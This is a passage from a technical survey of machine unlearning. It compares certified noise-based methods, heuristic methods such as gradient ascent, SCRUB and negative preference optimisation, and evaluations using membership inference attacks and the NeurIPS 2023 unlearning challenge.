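To get higher accuracy, the researchers used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. They kept it fixed and trained only a three-layer network of roughly 20,000 weights on top. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining the top layers. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the whole model only if nobody asks to delete the ImageNet photographs. Partial retraining makes the same assumption about public data.

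These savings probably don't come from anything the original model had learned. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues suggest that the model had kept useful information. But the weight decay in this run halved every weight at each step, so less than a billionth of each original weight remained after 30 steps. The savings more likely come from a better starting point for training or better-tuned settings.

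The noise listed for the experiments also appears too small for the stated guarantee. In one MNIST setting, the developer clips the model to length 0.01 and takes a single noisy step with σ = 0.028, but the paper lists σ = 0.097 for output perturbation with the same clipping length and guarantee. The single step needs at least as much noise as output perturbation, because the noise must hide almost the same initial gap and the gradient may widen it. With the largest possible gap, σ = 0.028 gives an ε of about 6.6 instead of 1. This does not affect the theorem, but the reported accuracies and savings probably correspond to a weaker guarantee.

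### Adding noise to one block at a time

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Their alternative divides the space of weights into k blocks at right angles to one another. The developer adds noise to one block and trains it while the others stay fixed, repeats this for each block, and then fine-tunes the whole network. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, so each block gets a share of the total privacy budget. The standard deviation of the noise stays the same, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the dimensions. With ten blocks, the noise of length 640 in the earlier example becomes about 200 per step. Every block eventually receives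 its full share of noise, but the network can adjust to each disturbance before the next one.

Dolgova and Stich also argue that a method with this worst-case guarantee can't be both accurate and much faster than the best available way of retraining. The certificate for noisy fine-tuning covers any two starting models of length at most C₀, including a random one. Suppose that, starting from the trained model, the procedure fails to reach a target accuracy within a certain number of steps in 10% of runs. At ε = 1, it can then fail in at most about 27% of runs that start from the random model. The procedure would therefore usually reach the same accuracy from a random start in the same number of steps, which would make it a fast way to retrain from scratch.

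The argument applies only when the number of steps is fixed in advance and the guarantee covers every starting point, so it does not rule out efficient certified unlearning in general. The definition of unlearning only requires comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on the retained data. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case gap of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between two such models. They train ten pairs of networks, where both networks in a pair share the same random choices but only one is trained with a forget set of the relevant kind included. Their estimate is a high value from the observed distances.

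The certificate therefore depends on the estimate being high enough. Even if the developer uses the largest of ten distances, a new pair drawn in the same way has a 1 in 11 chance of being further apart. That is much higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance of failure that δ appears to allow. If the estimate turns out to be too low, the developer can recalculate ε for the same model without repeating the unlearning, but the guarantee will be weaker.

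When both methods used this calibration, training in blocks lost less accuracy and recovered better than ordinary noisy fine-tuning. When the forget set was one whole class of CIFAR-10, the block method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining. But calibration requires ten pairs of training runs, which would take about 15 hours at 46 minutes per run, so the method saves time only if the developer can reuse the calibration for many similar requests. The method also needs the retained data for both the noisy steps and the final fine-tuning. The largest network tested was ResNet-18.

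### Noise that depends on the retained data

Differential privacy has to hide a record in any possible dataset, so its noise depends on the global sensitivity, the largest change that one record could cause in the worst dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, point out that unlearning has an easier task. Both the unlearned model and its reference use the same retained data R, so the noise only has to hide which records were added to R. They define the retain sensitivity of a procedure f as

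RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where the maximum is over all sets Z of at most m records. They prove that noise in proportion to this quantity is enough for an (ε, δ) certificate.

The median salary in a dataset shows the difference. Suppose salaries can range from 0 to 1,000,000, and the retained salaries near the median are 39,900, 40,000 and 40,100. Adding one record can move the median by at most 50, because the new median is halfway between 40,000 and a value at most 100 away. In the worst dataset, half of the salaries are near 0 and half are near 1,000,000, so one record can move the median by hundreds of thousands. Differential privacy can't simply use less noise for the first dataset, because the amount of noise might reveal which dataset the developer had. Unlearning can use less noise, because the reference procedure has the same retained data R and adds the same amount.

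For models with a strongly convex loss, the noise needed for a Newton update depends on the cube of the loss's curvature on the retained data. When this curvature is greater than the worst case, the update can need much less noise. In tests of logistic regression on MNIST, models with noise based on this curvature came close to the accuracy of retraining in settings where worst-case noise left them little better than random guessing.

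Heinzler and colleagues did not test a deep network. They compressed each image to at most 50 numbers in their unlearning experiments, and they assume full access to the retained data. The definition of retain sensitivity does not require convexity, but someone still has to calculate or bound the maximum over all possible sets Z. For a deep network, one additional record might lead training into a different valley of the loss, and there is no positive minimum curvature to limit the change.

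The certificate also protects only the deleted records. The amount of noise depends on R, so it may reveal something about the people whose data remain.

### Noise that depends on the deleted record

In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) adjust the noise to the record being deleted. An example that the model predicted well throughout training produced small gradients and so had little influence on the model.

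The developer can estimate each example's effect on the model during training by adding up how far its gradient moved the model. With a smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, later steps never enlarge the difference caused by an earlier one, so the sum is an upper limit on the example's total effect. The developer stores only this one number per example. After a deletion request, the developer takes a few noisy gradient steps on the retained data, with noise in proportion to the deleted example's number.

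This simple version applies when training adds no noise. For noisy training, Benarroch and colleagues have a proof only for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They tested it by estimating depth in photographs, using 38,400 image patches and a linear model with 1,537 inputs. The inputs came from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that stayed fixed. The median record needed one-eleventh as much noise as a uniform level that covered every record, and 98.9% of records needed less than half the uniform level. Unlearning took 80 gradient steps, compared with 800 for training.

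They also compared their method with a certified Newton step on a model whose training had not converged. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. It became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. The new method certified an ε between roughly 1 and 10 at every stage, because it follows the actual training steps and does not assume that the model has reached a minimum. Deep networks often have not reached one.

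The certificate from Benarroch and colleagues does not cover deep networks. When the loss is not convex, later training steps can enlarge a deleted example's effect, so adding up its gradients no longer gives an upper limit on that effect. The certificate also covers only one particular deletion request. The amount of noise reveals roughly how influential the deleted record was, and the researchers calculate this privacy leak separately.

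### Bounds on a model's outputs

In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare outputs to avoid the difficulty of comparing weights. Their method, SALA, adds to existing approximate methods. For each training example, it estimates the score the model would give if trained with that example and the score if trained without it. In classification, the score is the log-odds of the correct label. Unlearning then pushes the scores of the forget set towards the "without" estimates and keeps those of the retained data near the "with" estimates. It stops when a large enough share of the examples, such as 95%, have scores within a set range of their targets.

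The guarantee limits how much the distribution of an example's score can differ from its distribution under retraining. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the limit is about 0.10 with typical settings, assuming the estimated targets are exactly right. If unlearning and retraining were equally likely beforehand, someone who saw one such score could then correctly guess which one produced the model at most 55% of the time.

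This guarantee is much weaker than an (ε, δ) certificate for the whole model. A difference of 0.10 corresponds to ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, which is 10,000 times the usual δ of 0.00001. The guarantee also covers only one number that the model produces for one example, so the weights or the answers to other questions could still reveal the deleted data.

In return, the proof doesn't require the loss to have a particular shape, and Xiao and colleagues apply SALA to both classification and text generation. SALA normally needs the full training set. Estimating the targets can take tens of training runs, or a single run that trains two networks on different halves of the data and later merges them. A version that adjusts only the forget set still has a bound if the underlying unlearning method already preserves the model's behaviour on the retained data.

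### Network sizes and data access

| Method | Largest model tested | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step of Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | The forget set and samples of the retained data |
| Noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues | About 20,000 trainable weights, with or without a fixed ResNet-18 underneath | The retained data |
| Block-wise noise of Dolgova and Stich | ResNet-18 | The retained data, and paired training runs for calibration |
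| Retain sensitivity of Heinzler and colleagues | No deep network; at most 50 inputs in the unlearning tests | All the retained data |
| Per-record noise of Benarroch and colleagues | A linear model with 1,537 inputs from a fixed network | The retained data, and the deleted record or a number stored for it |
| Output bounds of Xiao and colleagues | Classification and text-generation models | The full training set, or only the forget set under an extra condition |

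The 7-billion-parameter language models in the curvature experiments are roughly 600 times as large as ResNet-18, so with the same σ, the noise vector would be about 25 times as long. Koloskova and colleagues name this dependence on the number of weights as a main limitation of their method. Certificates from surrogate data reduce the need for the retained data but require extra noise.

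## How do approximate methods without guarantees work, and what data do they need?

Heuristic methods train the model a little further, with an objective meant to undo the effect of the forget set. Most of those for language models minimise a sum of up to three terms, according to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*:

J(w) = a · Forget(w) + b · Retain(w) + c · Distance(w, ŵ).

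The first term is small when the model no longer does well on the forget set, and the second is small when it still does well on the retained data. The third penalises moving away from the original model ŵ. The weights a, b and c balance the three terms, and some methods set one weight to zero. Many methods for image classifiers have the same form.

A developer can minimise this sum with ordinary gradient steps on any trained network, without a Hessian, shards or training logs. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step, so unlearning is fast if it needs few steps. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) reports that three passes over the retained data took about 70 seconds for a ResNet-18. Retraining took 284 seconds on CIFAR-10 (20 passes) and 2,806 seconds on CIFAR-100 (200 passes). Unlearning was therefore 4 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 41 times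 as fast on CIFAR-100, mostly because the original training on CIFAR-100 was longer.

### Fine-tuning on the retained data

The simplest method drops the forget term and continues training on only the retained data. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to lose earlier learning when they train on something else. But the original model already fits the retained data, so the gradients are small, and no term in the objective raises the loss on the forget set. Shi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 retrained without those images classified 61% of them correctly, while the fine-tuned one classified 99.9% correctly.

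Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, tested a stronger version that freezes the early layers and trains the later ones from scratch on the retained data. It forgot more reliably, but the frozen layers still depend on the forget set.

### Gradient ascent on the forget set

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step:

w_{t+1} = w_t + γ g_F.

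Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. In the earlier regression, deleting (3,7) should move w from 2.07 to 1.6. With a step size of 0.1, two ascent steps on (3,7) move w to 1.84 and then to 1.39, past 1.6. The next two move it to 0.54 and −1.08. Each step is 1.9 times as long as the one before because the error on (3,7) keeps growing. The deleted point alone doesn't determine where to stop.

Classifiers and language models have a similar problem. Their usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label or next word, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that gradient ascent keeps changing the model just as fast after it has stopped predicting the label. In their tests on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, a language model trained with ascent briefly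 came closer to the retrained one and then began to produce gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

Many methods therefore alternate gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retained data. This usually slows the damage from ascent, but it does not always move the model in the right direction.

### When ascent moves the model away from the target

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute many of these failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retained data. The simplest case is a random forget set. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so its accuracy on them should be close to its accuracy on any new data. The probability that the two differ by at least t is at most

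2 exp(−2|F|t²),

where |F| is the number of examples in the forget set. For 5,000 images and a difference of 3 percentage points, this is about 0.025%. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a retrained network classified 92.6% of 5,000 randomly deleted CIFAR-10 images correctly. A method that drives this accuracy towards zero makes the model less like a retrained one.

Logistic regression shows that the first step can already be wrong. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues derive a formula for a model in which each feature has its own weight, using a slightly simplified loss. Suppose there are 900 retained examples and 100 to forget. One feature appears in 90 of the retained examples and 5 of the others, always with the same label. If the penalty on large weights has strength 0.1, the feature's weight w satisfies

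w e^w = s / 0.1,

where s is the share of examples that have the feature.

| Model | Share s | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95/1,000 = 9.5% | 0.549 |
| Retrained | 90/900 = 10% | 0.567 |
| Descent on retained data, ascent on forget set | 10% − 5% = 5% | 0.352 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the feature is rarer in the forget set than in the rest of the data. Ascent lowers it, because the five deleted examples supported a positive weight. After ascent, the weight is nearly 12 times as far from the retrained weight as the original was. Every step moves it further away, so even stopping early would be worse than leaving this weight unchanged.

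Fine-tuning afterwards cannot always repair the damage. In a second example, 14 points lie at four places on a line: five negative, four positive, one negative and four positive. The model has two parameters, and its best boundary classifies every point correctly except the single negative one. Two of the last four positive points are then to be deleted. Retraining without them gives the same boundary, with 11 points right and 1 wrong. But ascent on the two deleted points exactly cancels the gradients of the two retained points in the same place, so the model trains as if none of the four existed. It moves to a boundary that gets the single negative point right and both retained positive points wrong. This boundary is also a local minimum of the loss on the retained data, so fine-tuning on that data may not move the model away from it. Giving ascent less weight would fix this example, but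 Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar one exists for any weighting.

They also tested ascent, with and without descent, on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they compared how strongly 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained models preferred the correct label. Most runs either stayed close to the original model or badly damaged it. For the most influential training images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On one other forget set, some runs with descent made progress without breaking the model, but those runs used about 25% as much computation as retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

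When the forget set was ten random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to succeed. But the researchers could identify these runs only by comparing them with retrained models, which a developer would not have. Reporting only the best result from many learning rates and stopping points can make ascent look much more reliable than it is.

The proofs cover much simpler models than these networks, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues do not establish which kinds of dependence do the most harm. Their criticism applies to methods that deliberately worsen performance on the forget set, not to influence updates or certified methods.

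### Relabelling

Relabelling gives each forget example a wrong label, usually chosen at random, and trains the model on it in the ordinary way. Graves and colleagues proposed this alongside their method of subtracting recorded updates. Unlike the objective in gradient ascent, this one has a lower bound, so the steps become smaller as the model learns the new labels. For language models, the replacement label can be "I don't know" or an answer with invented details.

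Training on wrong labels also imitates retraining poorly. A model retrained without a particular photograph of a cat will probably still classify it as a cat, but relabelling trains the model to classify it as, for example, a truck. The model can then misclassify other cats too. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, used random relabelling to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories from a ResNet-50. Accuracy on the retained training images fell from 80% to 10%. SalUn, which also relabels but updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, left it at 40%.

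### Teacher and student models

Teacher–student methods keep a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and use its predictions to guide changes to a second copy, the student. One method, often called Bad Teacher, trains the student to imitate the original on the retained data and a deliberately incompetent model on the forget set.

SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, has only one teacher and trains the student to disagree with it on the forget set. It measures disagreement on an example x by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

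d(x; w) = Σ_k p_teacher(k | x) log [p_teacher(k | x) / p_student(k | x)],

where k runs over the possible labels. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the divergence is 0 for a student with the same probabilities, 0.37 for one that gives each label 50%, and 1.76 for one that reverses them. SCRUB minimises

(α/N_R) Σ_{x∈R} d(x; w) + (γ/N_R) Σ_{(x,y)∈R} ℓ(x, y; w) − (1/N_F) Σ_{x∈F} d(x; w).

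R is the retained data, F is the forget set, and N_R and N_F are their sizes. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on the retained data. The middle term is the ordinary training loss ℓ on the retained data. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set. The positive numbers α and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the last term alone, but this also reduced performance on the retained data. Minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate, because the same weights determine the outputs for both sets. SCRUB therefore alternates a pass over the forget set with a pass over the retained data, then finishes with extra passes over the retained data to recover any performance still lost there.

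The resulting model can be conspicuously bad on the forget set. This is acceptable if the aim is to remove a bias or an outdated fact, but it is a problem for privacy because an unusually large error can reveal that someone's record was deleted. A version called SCRUB+R saves a checkpoint after every pass and measures the final model's error on held-out examples that resemble the forget set. It then returns to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. When Kurmanji and colleagues deleted 100 images of one CIFAR-10 category, a membership inference attack was right 78% of the time against SCRUB, 59% against SCRUB+R and 54% against a retrained model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

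### Damping or resetting weights

Some methods look for the weights that matter most to the forget set and shrink them. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure each weight's importance with the diagonal of the Fisher information, as Fisher forgetting does. Let I_F be a weight's importance for the forget set and I_D its importance for the whole training set. If I_F is greater than α · I_D, the method multiplies the weight by

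min(λ I_D / I_F, 1).

Otherwise the weight stays the same. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important for the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its value, while one that is 5 times as important does not change.

The developer can compute I_D once after training, store one number per weight and discard the training data. A later deletion then needs only the forget set and these numbers, with no further training. The stored numbers still reflect the forget set, but Foster and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the forget set is a small part of the data. The method assumes that a network stores information specific to a few examples in weights that other examples hardly use. The developer also has to choose α and λ, and without any retained data it is hard to check whether the choice damaged the model.

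DeepClean makes a similar comparison but sets the selected weights to zero, then trains only those weights on the retained data. When Shi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a VGG-16 network, resetting alone left 16.5% accuracy on the retained data, and training the reset weights raised it to 95.6%. The training step was unnecessary when they deleted one whole category from CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the retained data was 99.9% after the reset alone, but the same experiment on CIFAR-10 left only 12.8%.

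### Negative preference optimisation

To prevent the collapse of language models under gradient ascent, Zhang, Lin and their co-authors propose negative preference optimisation (NPO). It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the responses in the forget set. Let r be the probability that the current model gives such a response, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

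(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

over the forget set. Its gradient is the gradient of ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the response is 100 times less likely than before, so the method mostly stops pushing on responses that the model has already lost. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, negative preference optimization (NPO) moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. When combined with a training loss on the retained data, NPO gave reasonable results on the TOFU benchmark with half of the dataset in the forget set, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

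In practice, NPO needs the retain term. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared NPO with and without it on MUSE, a benchmark in which 7-billion-parameter models have to unlearn news articles or Harry Potter books. On both tasks, NPO alone reduced the score for knowledge of the retained text to zero, as did gradient ascent. With a retain term that penalized departures from the original model's predictions on retained text, the score was 44 on the news task and 68 on the books, compared with 55 and 69 before unlearning.

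### What each method needs

The percentages in the table come from Shi and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, and the times in seconds come from Di Gennaro and colleagues' test on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Method | Data used at deletion | Stored state besides the model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Retained data | None | 2.5% of retraining |
| Gradient ascent alone | Forget set | None | 307 seconds |
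| Ascent with descent | Forget set and retained data | None | 907 seconds |
| Relabelling | Forget set, often with retained data | None | A few passes of ordinary training |
| Bad Teacher | Forget set and retained data | An incompetent teacher | 4% of retraining |
| SCRUB+R | Forget set, retained data and similar held-out examples | None before deletion; checkpoints during it | A few passes over both sets |
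| Selective synaptic dampening | Forget set | One importance value per weight | One pass over the forget set, after an earlier pass over all the data |
| DeepClean | Forget set and retained data | None | 2.5% of retraining |
| NPO with a retain term | Forget set and retained data | None | 983 seconds |

Most of these methods use retained data because a network uses the same weights for many examples, so a step that raises the loss on one example also changes the predictions for others. The forget set alone does not show which of those changes are harmful. Training on the retained data detects the harmful changes and corrects them.

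However, a method may not need to go through all the retained data repeatedly. *PURGE* (2026) describes a method that uses one batch of retained data alongside each batch of the forget set. The method took under 200 seconds to unlearn part of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, compared with about 45 minutes for retraining. Methods that use no retained data need a substitute for it, or they do more damage to the model.

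### Knowing when to stop

Developers often run these methods for a fixed number of steps, save several checkpoints and test them all afterwards. Margin self-correction (MASC), a method for language models by Di Gennaro and colleagues, avoids this with a rule for when to stop. At each position in a forget passage, MASC compares the original next word with the model's strongest alternatives. Training lowers the original word's score only where that word is still too dominant, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to what they were before unlearning. Training stops when the original word is no longer dominant at a large enough share of positions in 8 to 16 monitored passages.

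This limits the probability that the model repeats a passage exactly. If the original word has a probability of at most 0.5 at 45 of a passage's 50 positions, the probability of reproducing the whole passage is at most 0.5⁴⁵, or about 3 in 100 trillion. But the stopping rule checks an average over a few passages, so a single passage may exceed this limit, and the limit does not cover paraphrases.

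On TOFU, MASC took 88 seconds and preserved general performance best. Six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. On the Harry Potter task, MASC took 65 seconds and scored 31 for knowledge of the forget text and 65 for the retained text, close to the retrained model's 30 and 69. It did much worse on the news task, where stopping early did not prevent serious damage. Its score for retained knowledge was 23, compared with 55 for the retrained model.

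Di Gennaro and colleagues also applied MASC to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The larger models had memorised more before unlearning, but afterwards all the models retained similar amounts of the forget set, and the larger ones kept more of their other abilities.

### Forgetting beyond the last layer

A classifier can stop predicting a category because its last layer has changed, while its earlier layers still compute the features that identify that category. Someone who freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer can recover much of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues designed Erase at the Core to prevent this. They attach small extra networks at several depths of the model. At each depth, one loss moves the features of forget images towards those of retained images, and another trains the model to classify the retained images correctly. The method therefore needs both the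 forget images and the retained images, and it takes more computation than changing only the output.

Erase at the Core was tested by removing 100 ImageNet categories from a ResNet-50 and measuring how much information about them remained in the later layers. The scale assigns 1 to the original model and 0 to a model retrained without them. Erase at the Core scored 0.05, the best competing method 0.40, and SCRUB 0.70. Its test accuracy on the retained categories was 73.8%, compared with 77.6% for the retrained model.

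A second measure compares a model's features with those of the original model, and a score of 100 means they are equivalent. Lee and colleagues treat a lower score as better, and their method, Erase at the Core, scored 39. But the retrained model scored 86, so a network that has never seen the deleted categories still represents their images much as the original does. Judged against retraining, Erase at the Core changed these features far too much.

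## How close do approximate methods come to retraining?

On small image benchmarks, the best heuristic methods come within a few percentage points of a retrained model's average accuracy, with a fifth of the computation or less. Stricter tests, such as attacks tailored to individual examples, often detect traces of the deleted data.

### Accuracy on three sets of data

The simplest way to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one is to measure the accuracy of both on the forget set, the retained data and new test data. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and then deleted a random 10% of the training images. The original model classified 98% of the deleted images correctly, while a model retrained without them classified 55% correctly, the same as its accuracy on test images. Gradient ascent reduced the original model's accuracy on the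 deleted images to 33%, which is 22 points below the retrained model.

They combine the three comparisons into one number, the retention deviation:

|R_u/R_r − 1| + |F_u/F_r − 1| + |T_u/T_r − 1|.

R, F and T are the accuracies on the retained data, the forget set and the test data, while u marks the unlearned model and r the retrained one. The score is 0 when the two models' accuracies match exactly. In this experiment, gradient ascent scored 1.61, which is worse than the original model's 0.85 before any unlearning.

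An unlearned model can expose the deleted examples if its accuracy on them is too low. Suppose a retrained model would classify 90% of the forget set correctly, but the unlearned model classifies only 10% correctly. Someone has 1,000 records with their correct labels and knows that 100 were in the forget set and 900 were never in the training data, but not which are which. If the unlearned model is right on 90% of the 900 new records, it gets 90 of them wrong along with 90 of the deleted records, so half of its errors are deleted records. A retrained model would get 90 new records and 10 deleted records wrong, so deleted records would make up 10% of its errors, the same as their share of the 1,000 records.

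When a whole category is deleted, however, the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted data should be about zero. For example, a model retrained without any pictures of cats never learns to output the label "cat".

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's average accuracy exactly and still make very different predictions. If the retrained model is right on only one half of the forget set and the unlearned model is right on only the other half, both score 50%, but they disagree on every example.

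### Membership inference, on average and per example

A common membership inference test trains one simple classifier for all examples to distinguish the model's losses on the forget set from its losses on an equal number of unseen examples. If unlearning worked, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it was right 73% of the time for the original model and 49% for the retrained one.

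An attack that applies the same rule to every example is weak because some examples are harder than others. Suppose models that never saw an easy photograph give its correct label a probability of 99%, and models that unlearned it give 97%. For a hard photograph, the figures are 20% and 40%. No single threshold works for both, but an attacker who knows the typical values for each photograph can treat a probability below 98% as a sign of unlearning for the easy one and a probability above 30% as a sign of unlearning for the hard one.

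Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compared the two kinds of attack on image classifiers and on Google's PaLM 2 language model. In the per-example attack, the attacker finds the typical values by training many models, some that unlearn the example and some that never see it. This attack was much stronger, and it reduced or eliminated the privacy protection that several unlearning methods had seemed to offer in earlier tests.

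The protection was also uneven, with unlearning making some deleted examples harder to identify and others easier. After unlearning with two leading methods, more than half of the retained training examples leaked more information than before. Hayes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to stopping the procedure at the same point for all examples, even though a model unlearns some faster than others. A simple attempt to choose a stopping point for each example did not improve privacy.

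### The NeurIPS challenge

In 2023, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, hosted a public competition on unlearning that attracted 1,121 teams. Teams had to make a model that estimates people's ages from photographs forget some of the people it had trained on, in about 20% of the time needed for retraining. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring and analyses the leading entries.

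The scoring estimates ε from (ε, δ)-unlearning by trying to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, the organisers record how confidently many unlearned and many retrained models predict the correct label. They then look for a threshold, or a pair of thresholds, that best separates the two groups. Let a be the share of unlearned models that this test mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate is

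ε̂ = max{log[(1 − δ − a)/b], log[(1 − δ − b)/a]}.

If the test is no better than a coin flip, a and b are both 0.5 and the estimate is about 0. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the two logarithms are 1.50 and 2.08, and the estimate is the larger one, 2.08. A photograph's points halve with every increase of 0.5 in the estimate. The organisers average the points over the forget set, then multiply the average by the model's accuracy on the retained and test data relative to that of a retrained model.

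This estimate is not a certificate, because it uses only one number from each model's output and a better attack could find a larger difference. A thousand or so models are also too few to determine whether a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, a typical value for δ in a certificate.

The most careful version of the evaluation requires 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones, because it uses 1,024 of each and repeats the whole comparison 20 times. The competition used a version that takes less computation, with 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned copies of a single original. Triantafillou and colleagues found that this version underestimated the forgetting score of one leading entry, while other ways of reusing models gave similar scores and the same ranking as the full evaluation.

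Most entries first damaged the model, for example by resetting some of its weights or adding noise, then repaired it by training on the retained data. Several scored higher than five methods from earlier papers, including SCRUB and SalUn. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights before repair and lost the most points for accuracy.

Average accuracy predicted these scores poorly. Several methods were about equally close to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set but had very different forgetting scores.

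The competitors had designed and adjusted their methods for this scoring system, which gave them an advantage over the earlier methods. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some of the leading entries still beat the earlier methods after little or no adjustment, but others did not.

### The Deep Unlearn benchmark

Cadet and colleagues tested 18 approximate methods, including seven from the competition, on five image datasets. They used a ResNet-18 on all five and a small vision transformer on four, for nine combinations. For each combination, they deleted a random 10% of the training data and repeated the test with ten original models. They sorted the methods into best, middle and worst groups, once by retention deviation and once by resistance to the average membership attack.

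The table shows how often a selection of methods reached the best group, along with their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Best group for retention deviation | Best group against the attack | CIFAR-100 accuracy: retained / forget / test | Speed-up on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | – | 100% / 55% / 55% | 1× |
| Masked small gradients | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 91% / 38% / 38% | 4.5× |
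| Convolution transpose | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 99% / 53% / 53% | 11.8× |
| Fine-tuning | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 98% / 55% / 54% | 5.2× |
| Ascent with descent | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 89% / 59% / 49% | 12.1× |
| SCRUB | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 97% / 50% / 53% | 3.8× |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 34% / 33% / 24% | 40.0× |

Masked small gradients resets weights with small gradients and then trains on the retained data. It came second in the competition and had the best overall record here. Convolution transpose swaps the rows and columns of the network's image filters before retraining them. It came fifth in the competition, but Triantafillou's team could not reproduce it, so they left it out of their analysis. The competition's winner ranked only fourth on one of the two measures and fifth on the other. Fisher forgetting failed to produce a usable set of models in any of the nine combinations, and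 an influence-based method failed in six.

A method can rank well overall and still match retraining poorly on a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, masked small gradients had a retention deviation of 0.71, not much better than the original model's 0.85. Yet the average attack was right only 50% of the time, because accuracy had fallen equally on the forget set and the test data. The attack tests whether the model responds to deleted images as it does to unseen ones, which can be true even of a model much worse than a retrained one.

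Fine-tuning did surprisingly well in the test by Cadet's team. The fine-tuned network classified 55% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images correctly, the same as a retrained network. In the test by Shi and colleagues, a fine-tuned network still classified 99.9% of them correctly. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference, since Shi and colleagues used 2.5% of the computation of retraining and Cadet's team used about 19%.

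The methods also had the advantage of being tuned against a retrained model. For each method, the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings and chose the one that came closest to the retrained model's accuracy while resisting the average attack. A developer who had that retrained model could simply use it. If each trial is five times as fast as retraining, 300 trials take as much computation as 60 retrainings.

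The researchers then tested the most promising methods with a per-example attack on CIFAR-10, using 640 unlearned models for each method. Masked small gradients and convolution transpose both resisted it well. This is better evidence than the average attack provides, but it comes from one dataset and one type of network. In a separate check, no method consistently produced weights close to those of the retrained models.

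An attack can succeed even against a retrained model. For 10% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images, the average attack correctly guessed that the image was in the forget set for all ten retrained models, although none of them had been trained on it. If the guesses were independent coin flips, this would happen for about 0.1% of images. Some images have losses that lead the attack to place them in the forget set, so a correct guess is evidence of leftover influence only if the attack succeeds more often than it does against retrained models.

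### Can unlearning remove poisoned data?

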